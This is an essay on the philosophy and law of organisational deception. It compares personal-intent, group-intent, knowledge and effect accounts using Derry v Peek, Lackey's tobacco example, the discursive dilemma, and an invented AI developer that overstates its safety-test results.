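# When an organisation's misleading claim counts as deception: intent, knowledge and silence

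## What deception is, and why organisations make it hard to define

Deception ordinarily means getting someone to believe something false on purpose. Philosophers mostly start from one speaker and one listener, and the law of fraud grew up around a similar case, in which one person tells another something untrue and the other loses money by it. But companies, ministries and universities also make statements, and the public often has little else to rely on to judge whether a drug, a bank or an AI model is safe. When such a statement misleads people, it can be hard to say whether the organisation deceived them, because one person may have written the statement, others may have known it was misleading, and still others may have wanted the public to believe it.

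### Lying, misleading and deceiving

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. If Sophie tells Nicole "I didn't get any homework today", and Sophie knows that she did, she has lied, whether or not Nicole believes her. The example comes from the philosopher James Mahon's survey of rival definitions, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Whether an assertion is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Mahon retells a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner, trying to mislead his interrogators, tells them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true.

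Many definitions of lying require the speaker to intend to deceive. Others do not, because of cases like one from the philosopher Thomas Carson, in which a student who cheated tells a dean that he did not. The student knows that the dean will not believe him, but also that the dean punishes only students who confess. He wants his denial on the record and does not care what the dean thinks.

Misleading is much broader. It means causing or inviting a false belief, whether by a false statement, a true one or silence, and whether or not on purpose. In another of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday about "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Steffi has misled him, but nobody would blame her.

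Suppose John asks his girlfriend, Mary, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied. But if John concludes that she has not seen Valentino, she has deceived him, at least under what Mahon gives as the traditional definition: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Under this definition, a trick that fools nobody is only an attempt to deceive, whereas a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it.

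Philosophers have objected to every part of this definition. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, a man who has no opinion on whether a bridge is safe convinces a woman that it is, and he counts as having deceived her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Several writers argue that deception should include keeping a person in a false belief he already holds. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan went furthest. Their account includes allowing a false belief as well as causing one, and it does not require intention. Many other philosophers hold that nobody can deceive by accident, and they use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether on purpose or not.

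That last dispute matters most for organisations, and a definition should not settle it at the outset. From here on, "mislead" will therefore carry no accusation, and "deceive" will mean misleading in whatever way earns blame for deceit.

### The ladder of states of mind

There are several states of mind between that of Mary, who wants John to get it wrong, and that of Steffi, who has no idea that Paul has got it wrong. Criminal lawyers distinguish these more exactly than most people do. The standard American wording is in the *Model Penal Code* (1962), a template by the American Law Institute from which many US states have borrowed.

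Intention ranks highest. A person intends a result when it is her "conscious object" to bring it about. Foresight, which the Code calls acting "knowingly", comes next. Here she is aware that the result is practically certain to follow from what she does, but she acts for some other reason. LawShelf, a provider of online law courses, illustrates the difference with a woman who plants a bomb on an aeroplane to kill two passengers and kills all one hundred people on board. She intended two of the deaths and only knew that the other ninety-eight would follow. Few people would blame her much less for the ninety-eight, so the difference between intention and foresight matters little morally in this case. Whether it matters as little in deception is disputed.

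Recklessness ranks below foresight. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A negligent person does not notice the risk but should have, and the *Model Penal Code* requires that failure to be a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. Innocent error ranks lowest, because the person was wrong but had no good reason to suspect it. Proof of any of the four culpable states also satisfies a law that requires a lesser one, so proof of knowledge or purpose is enough where a law requires only recklessness.

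A speaker's state of mind about whether her words are true can differ from her state of mind about what the audience will conclude from them. The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, illustrates the difference with two versions of a public health official's announcement. In the first, he half remembers hearing that COVID-19 rates are going down and announces it at a press conference without checking. The claim is false, and Saul calls this negligent falsehood. In the second, he truthfully says that confirmed rates are declining. He knows about a shortage of tests, but it does not occur to him that people unaware of it will take the decline for good news. This is negligent misleading, and checking the sentence for accuracy would not have prevented it.

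The civil law of deceit also grades states of mind, and its best-known English case concerns a company's public statement. In 1883 the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth issued a prospectus inviting the public to buy shares. They wrote that an Act of Parliament gave the company the right to use steam power instead of horses, but the Act allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. Sir Henry Peek bought shares, the Board refused consent for most of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors for deceit. He lost at trial and won on appeal, but in *Derry v Peek* (1889) the House of Lords found for the directors because they had honestly believed what they wrote.

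In *Derry v Peek*, Lord Herschell held that fraud requires a false representation made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, without caring whether it is true or false. Carelessness in checking is not enough. It may be evidence that the speaker did not believe what he said, but someone who does believe it, even on poor grounds, has not committed fraud. The test therefore includes recklessness and excludes negligence, although "reckless" here means indifferent to the truth, which is not quite the conscious risk-taking of the American code. Lord Halsbury, who presided, thought the statement untrue and likely to mislead the sort of people who would buy shares, but he still agreed to clear the directors.

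### One mind and many

When Mary answers John, the same person remembers last night's date, chooses the words and wants John not to find out. Her motives may be mixed and her memory may be poor, but there is no doubt about whose state of mind is in question.

An organisation divides these things among people. In a company that sells AI models, engineers run the tests, a manager fixes the release date, somebody in communications writes the announcement, and a lawyer may strike out a sentence. The philosopher Säde Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, points out that large organisations need to divide knowledge as well as work, and that they speak through people they have authorised to do so. In one of her examples, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2019 that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists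 had been writing otherwise in reports for years. The administrator may have sincerely believed the statement, even though the scientists whose job it was to know did not.

The same problem arose on a small scale in the tramway case. Peek sued five directors, and his barristers had to admit before the House of Lords that the evidence was not the same for all of them. They argued that Derry had never considered whether the statement was true, and that Wakefield and Wilde knew the company still needed consent but assumed it would come. They could succeed against Moore only if a lack of reasonable grounds was enough for deceit. Lord Halsbury said he would have liked to hear from the draftsman of the prospectus and to learn what discussions had led to the special prominence of steam power. The judges could decide the case without that evidence because they took all five directors to be honest.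 If one director had known the truth while another approved the wording in good faith, they would have had to decide whose state of mind counted.

Deception by an organisation is still hard to define when the organisation is treated as a person. The *Model Penal Code* defines "person" to include a corporation when relevant, so a corporation can be accused of acting knowingly. But the definition alone does not specify which employee's knowledge counts as the corporation's.

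### Five versions of one announcement

An invented example will help in comparing answers. A developer, meaning a company that builds and releases AI models, puts a new model through forty safety tests before release. The model fails two of them. Those two tests are then made easier, and the model passes them on its second attempt. The company's press officer writes on its website, "The model passed all our safety tests." Readers take this to mean that the model met the standard the company originally set, and some decide to use the model partly for that reason.

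One could defend the sentence as literally true, since the model did eventually pass every test that was in the set at the time, but readers come away with a false belief. The words, the readers and this false belief are the same in all five versions. The versions differ only in the people in the company and in what they knew, wanted and did.

- Case A: The press officer knew about the failures and the easier retest, and she wanted to fool readers.
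- Case B: She knew the same facts and expected the post to fool readers. That was not her aim, though. She had a deadline to meet, and this was the sentence she had ready.
- Case C: She did not know. An engineer did know, read the post when it appeared, and said nothing.
- Case D: One engineer knew that the model had failed two tests and thought that the retest was a fair one. Another engineer knew that the retest was easier but not why anyone had run it. Nobody held both facts.
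- Case E: Everyone in the company believed the claim. (Suppose that a software update had swapped in easier versions of the two tests and rerun them, and that nobody had read the log.) A month later the truth came out, and the company left the page as it was.

### Four answers, and what depends on them

Philosophers, courts and regulators have given at least four accounts of when an organisation deceives. On the personal-intent view, it deceives only if some person in it intends to deceive. On the group-intent view, an organisation can have its own beliefs and intentions, so it can deceive even if no member intends to. On the knowledge view, speaking while knowing that the audience will come away with a false belief is enough, even if nobody aims at that result. On the effect view, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable audience about something that matters to them,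 whatever anyone intended or knew.

Whether people call the post deceptive affects what they do, even though its readers are equally wrong in every version. Most obviously, it affects whom they blame. Calling someone a deceiver is a judgement about her character, and Lord Bramwell, another of the judges in the House of Lords, was openly relieved to clear "five men of good character and conduct" of the charge. If an organisation can deceive without any deceiver in it, then the blame falls either on the organisation alone or on people who do not deserve it.

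Trust works somewhat differently, because it concerns future claims. A reader who learns that the press officer set out to fool her has reason to doubt everything else the press officer writes. If the claim was misleading because two engineers never compared notes, she can still believe that everyone at the company is honest, but she should trust its next announcement less, since the company has no reliable way of getting what its engineers know into what it publishes.

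The legal classification of a misleading claim determines what the injured party can get and from whom. Peek could not recover damages for deceit from directors who had believed their own prospectus. Lord Bramwell noted, however, that a material misrepresentation may entitle the other party to undo a contract even without fraud. How much fault a claimant must prove depends on the remedy, and a claimant who alleges more than he can prove may lose a case that he could have won by alleging less.

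The five versions also differ in what needs repair. People may owe a correction even when nobody did anything wrong. Saul describes the statistician Walter Mebane, who wrote in 2006 that a certain test on the digits of vote counts was worth taking seriously as a check for election fraud. After the 2020 US election, conspiracy theorists applied the test to precinct totals, for which it does not work, and Mebane published a new paper to say so. Saul does not think Mebane misled anyone in 2006. Correcting the developer's page would also help readers in all five versions. But it would not address a press officer's willingness to fool people, and disciplining her would not get the two engineers to talk to each other.

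## The view that some person must intend to deceive

The personal-intent view is appealing because of cases like Mary's and Steffi's. Both women told the truth and left a man with a false belief, but only Mary deceived, and the obvious difference is that she was trying to. If deceit is a wrong done with a purpose, somebody must have that purpose. A company has no mind beyond those of its people, so it must be one of them.

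Researchers who study lying also often require an intent to deceive. In *Prevalence of Lying in America*, a study of how often people lie, Serota et al. (2010) wrote that falsity does not make a statement a lie, since "it is the intent that distinguishes the lie". Jenkins and Delbridge (2020), in *Exploring Organizational Deception*, define a lie as a false statement made with the intent to deceive. Participants in the *Deceptive Communication* experiment preferred evading the truth to lying outright, and a test of intent applies to both.

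Intention here includes means as well as ends. Suppose a sales manager tells customers that his software has passed a security audit, when it has not. He only wants to sell the software and would be just as happy if they bought it without believing him. But his plan works by getting them to believe him, so he intends them to. One test is whether the plan would have failed if the audience had known the facts.

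### What "the company wanted" is short for

Diamantis (2019), in *The Law's Missing Account of Corporate Character*, notes that people commonly call corporations honest or deceitful, and that the law has rules for attributing acts and mental states to corporations, though none for attributing character. A defender of the personal-intent view has to treat such talk as shorthand, like "the White House is furious". *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* makes the stronger claim that it is a mistake to treat corporations as moral agents at all.

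The simplest account of the shorthand is the summative one, on which a group believes something if all or nearly all of its members believe it. One can say the same about what a group intends. Hormio cites the philosopher Anthony Quinton as someone who takes this approach. It works for a family that wants to move house but badly for deception, because a company could deceive the public when three of its five thousand people want it to and the rest would be appalled.

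It helps to count only the members whose job covers the matter. Hormio's account of group belief, which is not purely summative, requires a significant proportion of the "operative members", those with authority in the relevant field. They need not be a majority. For example, if the singer and bass player of a five-member band founded it and write all its songs, she thinks those two can tell a journalist which song the band considers its best. The belief must also concern the group's business. A stationery company does not have a view about screenwriting just because everybody who works there admires the same screenwriter.

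This gives some idea of whose intentions matter, but it does not explain how one press officer's act can also be the company's. In *Proxy Agency*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2017) explains this without assuming that any mind exists besides those of the company's members.

Ludwig starts with roles that exist only because people accept them. A piece of wood is the king in a game of chess because both players treat it as the king, and a person is a spokesperson because a group and its audience treat her as one. In the simplest case, the members of a group agree on a message and appoint somebody to deliver it. The audience knows this and recognises that she is speaking in her role. When she delivers the message, her words count as the group's announcement, and the group has committed itself to act accordingly. Each step requires only that individual people intend and accept things.

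Most real spokespeople have more freedom than this, and Ludwig explains the consequences using a power of attorney. If he lets an agent invest his money as she thinks best, he buys whatever shares she buys in his name, but he does not intentionally buy those particular shares. Similarly, if a club leaves hiring to its president, who hires John Smith and Mary Jones, the club has hired them, although its members never shared an intention to hire those two. Ludwig thinks that saying the club hired them intentionally can only mean that the club intentionally hired staff, or that the president intentionally hired Smith and Jones. Authority can also pass down a chain, as when managers hire the people who will represent a firm. Employees who join later accept the whole structure, much as people accept a contract without reading the fine print.

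On Ludwig's account, the press officer's authority to speak for the developer in the five cases determines whether the company announced that its model had passed all its safety tests. Whether the company meant to deceive anyone is a separate question, which depends on what she or the people who decided on the announcement intended. On this view, the company has no further intention of its own. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), Ludwig argues more generally against taking literally the idea that a corporation has beliefs and goals that the people in it lack.

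However, what a proxy does is not always something the group does. Ludwig notes that a company announces a layoff when its spokesperson does, but that citizens do not vote on a bill when their representatives vote on it. It is not obvious whether deceiving is like announcing or like voting in this respect. The personal-intent view states only a necessary condition, and its defenders still have to say whose intentions count. The natural answer is those of people using authority the company gave them. A press officer who sets out to fool readers in the company's name would then make the company a deceiver, while a cleaner who hopes that readers will be fooled would not.

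### The argument from fairness

Large organisations publish many mistakes, most of them without malice. Suppose a hospital tells patients that the wait for an operation is six weeks when it is really nine, because a clerk copied last year's figure. Patients rely on the statement, and somebody in another office had the right number. The clerk was careless, and the hospital owes its patients a correction and perhaps more. But saying that the hospital deceived them accuses it of something that nobody there did. If such mistakes counted as deception, bigger organisations would face the accusation more often, since they publish more errors and are more likely to employ somebody who knew better. Honest mistakes would also start to look like fraud where money was at stake.

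"Deceptive" would also mean little more than "wrong", and people could no longer use it to identify whose other claims to doubt. Even Hormio, who thinks that a group can lie through a sincere spokesperson, distinguishes group lies from honest mistakes.

I think this argument succeeds against any account that counts the hospital as a deceiver, but it does not establish that an organisation deceives only if some person intends to deceive.

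It shows that deceit requires a guilty state of mind, but intention is only one such state. The press officer in Case B knew that readers would get the wrong idea, so she made no honest mistake, and one can call her a deceiver without calling the clerk one. Comparing Mary with Steffi does not settle the matter either, because Mary both knew what John would conclude and wanted him to conclude it.

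So the defender needs a reason to treat wanting readers to be fooled as different in kind from expecting them to be. One possible reason is that someone who aims to create a false belief will work to protect it. If readers begin to doubt the post, the press officer in Case A will look for another way to convince them, while the one in Case B may answer their questions. The two women can therefore be expected to act very differently from then on, but they differ much less in how they have treated the readers they have already misled.

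### Lying for the boss

The philosopher Roy Sorensen objects in *Lie for Me* (2022) that the intent condition looks plausible only because philosophers study small examples with one speaker, one listener and one assertion. In these examples, the person who speaks is also the person with the motive, but in an organisation they can be different people. An employee who lies for her boss need not share his motive to deceive, because she is lying to show loyalty, which she does even if nobody believes her. Her plan, unlike the sales manager's, would succeed with an audience that knew the facts. Sorensen concludes that the condition cannot be extended from a conversation to a firm.

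The obvious reply is that the boss intends to deceive the audience. He has authority over what the company publishes, and he uses the employee to say it. Some courts look to the speaker's own state of mind, but the personal-intent view requires only that some person, not necessarily the speaker, intend to deceive. This reply does not excuse the employee. Garcia-Godinez's *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) develops an account on which a proxy and the party she acts for can both be responsible, each for their own contribution.

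The reply concedes that the employee lied without intending to deceive, which some philosophers think impossible. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023), in *Don't be deceived*, defend the traditional definition of lying, which requires an intent to deceive, against the objection from bald-faced lies. These are lies so blatant that the liar seems to have no hope of fooling anyone, such as the cheating student's denial to the dean. *Bald-faced lying to institutions* replies that their argument shows only that some people who tell such lies to institutions or large audiences intend to deceive someone. Others, like the student, are trying to manipulate the institution. *Lying and Deception* defends the intent condition, arguing that without it we cannot explain some moral features of lying. But this dispute is about what makes a statement a lie, so a defender of the personal-intent view can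 lose it and still hold that deception requires somebody who intends it.

Sorensen's example becomes harder to answer if we remove the scheming boss. Suppose a press officer writes a misleading sentence because she thinks her manager would like it. The manager approves it because he thinks the chief executive would like it, but the chief executive has never thought about it and would have been content with an accurate one. Both employees knew that readers would get the wrong idea, but each was only trying to please someone higher up. On the personal-intent view, the company did not deceive anyone. That is hard to accept, it seems, because the two employees knew the sentence would mislead readers.

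### Keeping the speaker in the dark

Sincere speakers raise a different problem. Hormio holds that the Environmental Protection Agency's 2019 statement on climate change was a lie, whatever its administrator believed, because it conflicted with what the agency knew and no new evidence explained the change. On the personal-intent view, the agency misled people but did not deceive them, unless somebody with authority over the statement wanted the public to believe something false.

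If only what the speaker knew and intended counted, a company could avoid the charge of deceit by keeping its spokespeople ignorant. A manager at the developer could tell the test team not to share failed results outside the team. If the press officer then asked how the model did, she would receive a list of forty passed tests and write her sentence in good faith.

Defenders answer that keeping somebody ignorant is a deliberate act. The manager wants readers to believe something false and uses an honest colleague to convince them, as he might give a friend a false message to deliver. They say the same of a press officer who stays away from the test team so that she can write what she likes. Experiments on chosen ignorance suggest that people do avoid inconvenient facts in this way.

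This answer is right about the manager, but it depends on his reason for restricting the test results. Companies restrict information for many reasons, such as stopping leaks to competitors or sparing colleagues a long report. A manager who restricts test results to stop leaks acts intentionally and leaves his press officer ignorant of them, but he does not intend to deceive the public.

Often nobody arranges the ignorance. When the developer had twelve employees, the press officer heard about failed tests over lunch. Then the company grew and the test team moved to another building. Because few people read the weekly report, somebody cut it to final results only. Each change had an ordinary reason, but together they kept news of failed first attempts from the people who write announcements. The company now regularly publishes claims that are more favourable than its test records, and it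 sells more as a result.

The defenders' answer does not work here, because nobody is intentionally keeping anyone ignorant. It may work later, if an executive notices the pattern and keeps the short report because the rosy claims help sales. From then on, she intends the deception. But if she notices and does nothing because she is busy, she only foresees it, and if nobody notices, nobody even foresees it. A defender can consistently say that the company is negligent, should pay for the harm and must mend its reporting, without calling it deceitful. The drawback is that if two companies publish the same misleading claims for years and profit equally from them, only the one where someone intends to mislead counts as deceiving.

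Some philosophers would question whether a purpose needs a mind behind it. *Institutions, Generic Agency, and the Agent-Exclusion Problem* (2020) quotes Ludwig's remark that institutions "obviously do not constitute in any ordinary sense a thinking being". The philosopher Michael Bratman agrees, but suggests that institutions might be agents in some more generic sense. Biologists say that a wasp digs a burrow for the purpose of laying her eggs, without meaning that she thought about it. Perhaps the developer's reporting system has the purpose of producing rosy claims in a similar sense, if it survives because those claims benefit the developer. A defender of the personal-intent view can grant this and reply that nobody blames the wasp, so blame for deceit seems to need more than a purpose of that kind.

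### Verdicts on the five cases

On the personal-intent view, the developer deceived its readers in Case A because its press officer wanted to fool them and used the authority the company had given her to do it.

In Case B it did not, even though she knew what readers would think. She needed a sentence before her deadline, and the post would have met that need just as well if every reader had understood what happened with the two tests. This verdict is the hardest of the five to accept, because the fairness argument gives no reason to excuse her.

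On this view, whether the company deceived in Case C depends on why the engineer said nothing. If he disliked confrontation and stayed silent for that reason, or assumed that someone else would speak up, nobody intended the false belief and the company did not deceive. If he kept quiet so that readers would go on believing the post, he did intend it. Even then, a defender of the view has to decide whether the intentions of an engineer with no authority over announcements count.

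There was no deception in Case D, because neither engineer knew enough to see that the post was misleading, so neither could have intended it to mislead. In Case E the company did not deceive anyone when it published the claim. If somebody left the page up a month later so that new readers would believe it, the company began to deceive at that point, but if everybody forgot about the page, the company continued to mislead people without deceiving them.

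## The view that the organisation itself can intend to deceive

On the group-intent view, a company can literally want to hide something even if none of its employees do. The company does not have to be conscious. Some defenders of the view are functionalists, who hold that a state is an intention because of what it does. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, explains that on such accounts a group has an intention if some state of its organisation takes in the group's beliefs and desires and turns them into action. Many different combinations of members' attitudes could produce the same state.

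If that is right, the developer whose shortened weekly report kept leading to rosy claims might have been deceiving people all along, even though no employee planned it. The best-known reason to think that a group's attitudes can differ from its members' is a puzzle about voting.

### How a board can reject what most of its members think

The puzzle is known as the discursive dilemma, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have built a theory of group agents around it. Suppose the developer's board has three members, who agree to call a new model safe if and only if testing was complete and the results were within limits. They answer as follows.

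| | Was testing complete? | Were the results within limits? | Is the model safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board will say no if it votes directly on whether the model is safe. If it instead votes on the two questions about testing and draws the conclusion that follows, it will declare the model safe, although two of its three members think it is not. No member has reasoned badly, but the three majority answers contradict each other, so the board needs a rule about which votes count. Its conclusion therefore depends on that rule as well as on its members' opinions.

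When a decision depends on three conditions instead of two, a group that votes on each condition can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. In a review of the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's 2021 book *The Epistemology of Groups*, Dunn gives the example of three workers deciding whether to give up some pay for new safety equipment. They will do it if there is serious danger, the equipment would work and the sacrifice is bearable. If each worker rejects a different condition, every condition still passes by two votes to one, so the group concludes that the pay cut is warranted even though all three workers disagree.

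The same arithmetic applies to a plan to deceive. The directors might agree to stay silent about the failed tests, so that customers go on thinking the model passed first time, if three conditions hold: disclosure would reduce sales, no law requires it, and nobody outside is likely to find out. Each director rejects a different condition, but the plan still goes through, so the board has a plan to deceive its customers that no director wanted.

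A defender of the personal-intent view can reply that somebody still has to carry out the plan. If the directors see the outcome and send it to the press office anyway, they have adopted it. But they may send it on only because the rule tells them to, and the press officer may be told only to list final results. So a group could intend a deception that none of its members intends, though boards that vote in this way must be rare.

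### Whether the board lied

Whether the board in the table lied when it declared the model safe depends partly on what it believed. On a premise-based theory of group belief, a group believes the premises that enough of its members accept, and whatever follows from them. By that theory, the board believed the model was safe when it said so.

Lackey rejects this theory. On her account, a group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their reasons, taken together, are not seriously incoherent. Two of the three directors think the model is unsafe, one because of the results and the other because of the missing tests, and both reasons could be good. So the board seems to believe that the model is unsafe.

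Dunn questions how groups like this one should respond to new evidence. If it turned out that testing was complete after all, Member 3 would lose his reason for thinking the model unsafe but Member 2 would keep hers, and it is unclear whether the board should then change its mind. Dunn's example is a group of security advisers who all think a country is stable, some because of its economy and others because of its politics. Lackey could reply that such groups have no belief, but Dunn suggests that few groups would then have any.

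Hormio distinguishes a group's beliefs from its official positions. A hiring committee bound by rules from higher up may choose a candidate no member considers the best. Hormio denies that the committee then believes this candidate is the best. She allows that the outcome could be the members' belief if they were content with the procedure because they thought no ideal one existed.

Even if the board believed that the model was unsafe, it had no intention to deceive so long as the directors chose their voting rule in good faith. Readers may still be misled, since most people would assume that when a board calls a model safe, a majority of its directors think so. The directors can work out from the tally that readers may be misled, but knowing this does not give the board the aim of misleading anyone. It would be different if the chairman had worked out beforehand that a vote on safety would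 fail and had therefore switched to voting on the premises.

### Lackey's definition and the tobacco company

On Lackey's definition, a group lies to someone if it states something, believes it is false, and intends to be deceptive about it in making the statement. "Being deceptive" includes concealing information as well as trying to create a false belief.

On Lackey's account, as on Ludwig's, a group can make a statement through an authorised spokesperson. The spokesperson must mean to convey the information but need not consult anyone beforehand, and the group has made the assertion even if every member would protest. Lackey ties a group's beliefs to its members much more closely than she ties its assertions to them. According to Dunn, her reason is that people can authorise someone else to speak for them but not to believe for them.

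Much of the debate is about Lackey's argument against joint-acceptance theories of group belief, such as Margaret Gilbert's. On these theories, a group believes what its members jointly accept or commit themselves to as a group. *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* (Schwengerer, 2022) illustrates their appeal with a board that settles on Maggie as the best candidate for a job, although every director privately ranked her second or third. It seems natural to say that the board thinks Maggie is the best.

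Lackey replies with a stylised version of Philip Morris, the cigarette company. All its directors believe that smoking is addictive and causes disease. Because of the money at stake, they jointly accept, as the company's position, that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and the company prints this in its advertisements. If joint acceptance is enough for a group to believe something, the company believes its own advertisements and has not lied. Lackey thinks it plainly did lie, and concludes that the theory is wrong. If the theory were right, directors who wanted to say something false could avoid lying by first agreeing to accept it.

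Schwengerer accepts that the company did not lie and tries to explain why people blame it anyway. If the scientific evidence belongs to the company as well as to its directors, the company is at fault for holding a belief that contradicts its own evidence. If the directors have also jointly refused to accept the studies as evidence, the company's beliefs are consistent, but it lacks evidence it ought to have. He compares this with a physicist who protects his pet theory by avoiding any lecture or article that might refute it.

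This explains why one might call the company a bad investigator. It explains less well the complaint of a smoker who relied on the advertisements, which is that the people behind them knew the truth and did not want her to know it.

In a paper for the University of Kent's *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society*, Liam Kofi Bright questions Lackey's requirement that a theory of group belief preserve the difference between what groups believe and what they lie about. One of her arguments for this requirement depends on explication, which means replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one that suits some purpose. Bright argues that explication does not support the requirement. One possible reason is that a concept designed to predict what committees will do, for example, need not match everything people ordinarily say about lying.

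The Philip Morris example, though, matters less to the question of deception than the amount of argument about it suggests. Every director wants the public to believe something that he thinks is false. The personal-intent view already counts that as deception, so we don't need a theory of group belief to explain what the directors did wrong.

### Lying and misleading by groups

Neri Marsili objects to a different part of Lackey's theory. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, he imagines a company, Nicotella, which discovers just before a launch that the batteries in its e-cigarettes can explode. The board conceals the finding and tells the marketing department to claim only that the smoke is safe, which is true. Customers conclude that the product is safe. On Lackey's account, a group asserts whatever its spokesperson means to convey, so Nicotella has asserted that its e-cigarettes are safe,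 and has lied.

Marsili thinks this erases the difference between lying and misleading. On his amended account, a group lies only if its spokesperson explicitly states the claim, presents it as true, and commits the group to it with the group's authority. By that standard, Nicotella misled its customers without lying to them, although Marsili adds that it is still guilty of intentional deception.

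He also drops the requirement that a lying group intend to deceive, because he thinks that groups, like the cheating student, can tell bald-faced lies. In his example, a hypothetical Volkswagen keeps denying what everyone knows about its emissions tests, only because a legal loophole protects its directors until the company admits the truth. On his account, a group also need not be certain that its statement is false, only more confident that it is false than that it is true. In another of his examples, a government's security council lies by announcing that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction when it thinks this unlikely. Dropping the need for certainty seems sensible, because organisations often have to speak before they have all the evidence.

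By Marsili's standard, the developer may not have lied in any of the five cases, because its post was arguably true. It could still have deceived people, as Nicotella did. The remaining question is when a group intends to deceive, and for that Lackey refers her readers to other people's theories of group intention.

### A spokesperson who does not know

Hyska argues that leaving this open lets groups escape the charge of lying. In one example, a reporter asks a drug company's spokesperson whether its slow-release opioid is safe if someone crushes the pill. The spokesperson does not know, guesses that the company thinks it is safe, and says that it is. But the directors have seen confidential tests showing that crushing the pill defeats the slow release and increases the risk of overdose and addiction. On Lackey's theory, the company has asserted something that it does not believe.

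On many theories of group intention, including Gilbert's and Michael Bratman's, a company intends to deceive only if its members themselves have that intention or commit themselves to it. These directors do not find out about the statement until later, so on those theories the company did not intend to deceive and therefore did not lie. The theories give the same result when Hyska adds an executive who kept everyone uninformed precisely so that nobody could say the company intended to deceive.

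To avoid this result, Lackey needs a theory on which a group can intend something that few or none of its members know about. Hyska thinks Lackey's own principle rules this out. The principle allows a group's states to be independent of its members' states only where one person can authorise another to do the thing for her, and nobody can authorise someone else to intend for her. If Lackey gives up the principle, she loses her reason for treating group assertion and group belief so differently.

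The personal-intent view counts the scheming executive's case as deception, because he wants the public to be fooled. A group theory that requires most directors to intend the deception would miss this case, and so does worse than the simpler view it was supposed to improve on.

Hormio instead examines the relation between what an organisation says and what it knows. She proposes two conditions for an honest statement by an organisation with expertise. First, the statement must not conflict with the organisation's earlier statements, its knowledge, or the beliefs of the relevant subgroups, unless there is a coherent reason for the change. Second, if the subject falls within its expertise, the organisation must have formed its position in good faith from the best evidence available.

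Hormio tests these conditions on an invented oil company. Its scientists report to the board that climate science is sound and the danger is serious. The directors sincerely regard climate change as a socialist ploy, and the company places a newspaper advertisement saying that the science is poorly understood. Hormio says that the company lied, because its scientists are the operative members on the reliability of climate science and their report reached the board. Hiring consultants with more convenient opinions would not change this. The company could honestly have said that the science was reliable but that acting on it now would cost too much.

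Hormio also suggests distinguishing a lie from a mistake by looking at how far the statement departs from what the organisation knew and how often the organisation repeats the claim.

These are useful signs that an organisation's public statements no longer reflect what it knows. It is harder to accept Hormio's view that they amount to an intention, and that the deception lies in the incoherence itself, because a badly run company will also contradict its own files. The oil company's directors were dogmatic and ignored their own experts, but they were trying to tell the public what they believed was true. To show that the company aimed to make the public believe something false, one would want to know what it gained from the contradiction and why the contradiction persisted.

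### Intention in procedures and routines

In the late 1970s the philosopher Peter French proposed that a company's intentions could be found in how it makes decisions. A company has a structure of offices, which sets who reports to whom and who may decide what. It also has rules, many of them in its basic policies, for what counts as a company decision. French held that if the directors follow the procedure and the decision fits the policies, the company has acted for a reason of its own, which is distinct from any director's private reason for voting, such as pleasing a friend.

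French's idea is easiest to apply when an organisation has meeting minutes and a written policy. But a company that deceives people is unlikely to have a policy of doing so, and its written rules may have little to do with how its employees work.

The legal scholar Elise Bant therefore starts from what a company does. In her model, "systems intentionality" (Bant 2025, in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*), a company pursues its ends through its systems of conduct, policies and practices as it actually runs them, and an observer can infer its state of mind from them. A system may include people, contractors and software, and it may have developed without anyone approving it. An employee's private thoughts while carrying out her step usually do not matter.

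Bant illustrates this with a cook who follows a cake recipe. We can tell that he means to bake a cake without reading his mind, even if a machine beats the eggs or a malicious helper folds in the flour believing it will ruin the cake. Suppose instead that the cook says he is making a cake but produces pancakes. He may claim that something went wrong, and this may be true, perhaps because the food processor broke or a relative sabotaged the batter. But if he makes pancakes every week and never changes the recipe, we should conclude that he wants to make pancakes.

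Bant distinguishes a general intention to engage in conduct from a specific intention to produce its results. A company that runs a system always intends the conduct that makes up the system. To decide whether it also intends the results, one looks at the system's features, including the steps it leaves out, its default settings and what the company does when something goes wrong. Bant also holds that a company knows the critical features of any system it runs successfully, because otherwise the system would work only by luck. She thinks a company that says its system malfunctioned should have to prove it.

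### Productivity Partners

The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, considered this model in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran a college that sold vocational courses. Under a government loan scheme, the state paid eligible students' tuition fees directly to the college, as Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot explain in a passage that *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024) reproduces. There was a known risk that people would enrol without realising it, or in unsuitable courses, and would still be enrolled on the date when the college could claim their fees. The college removed its safeguards against this risk.

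Australia's consumer regulator accused the college of unconscionable conduct and accused Blake Wills, a senior executive, of being knowingly concerned in it. The High Court ruled against both the college and Wills.

Two of the seven judges, Gordon and Edelman, separately used reasoning like Bant's to find that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally. Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Edelman observed that a court using this approach can find that a corporation had a state of mind without first finding a responsible individual who had it. Bant thinks two more judges, Steward and Beech-Jones, arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis.

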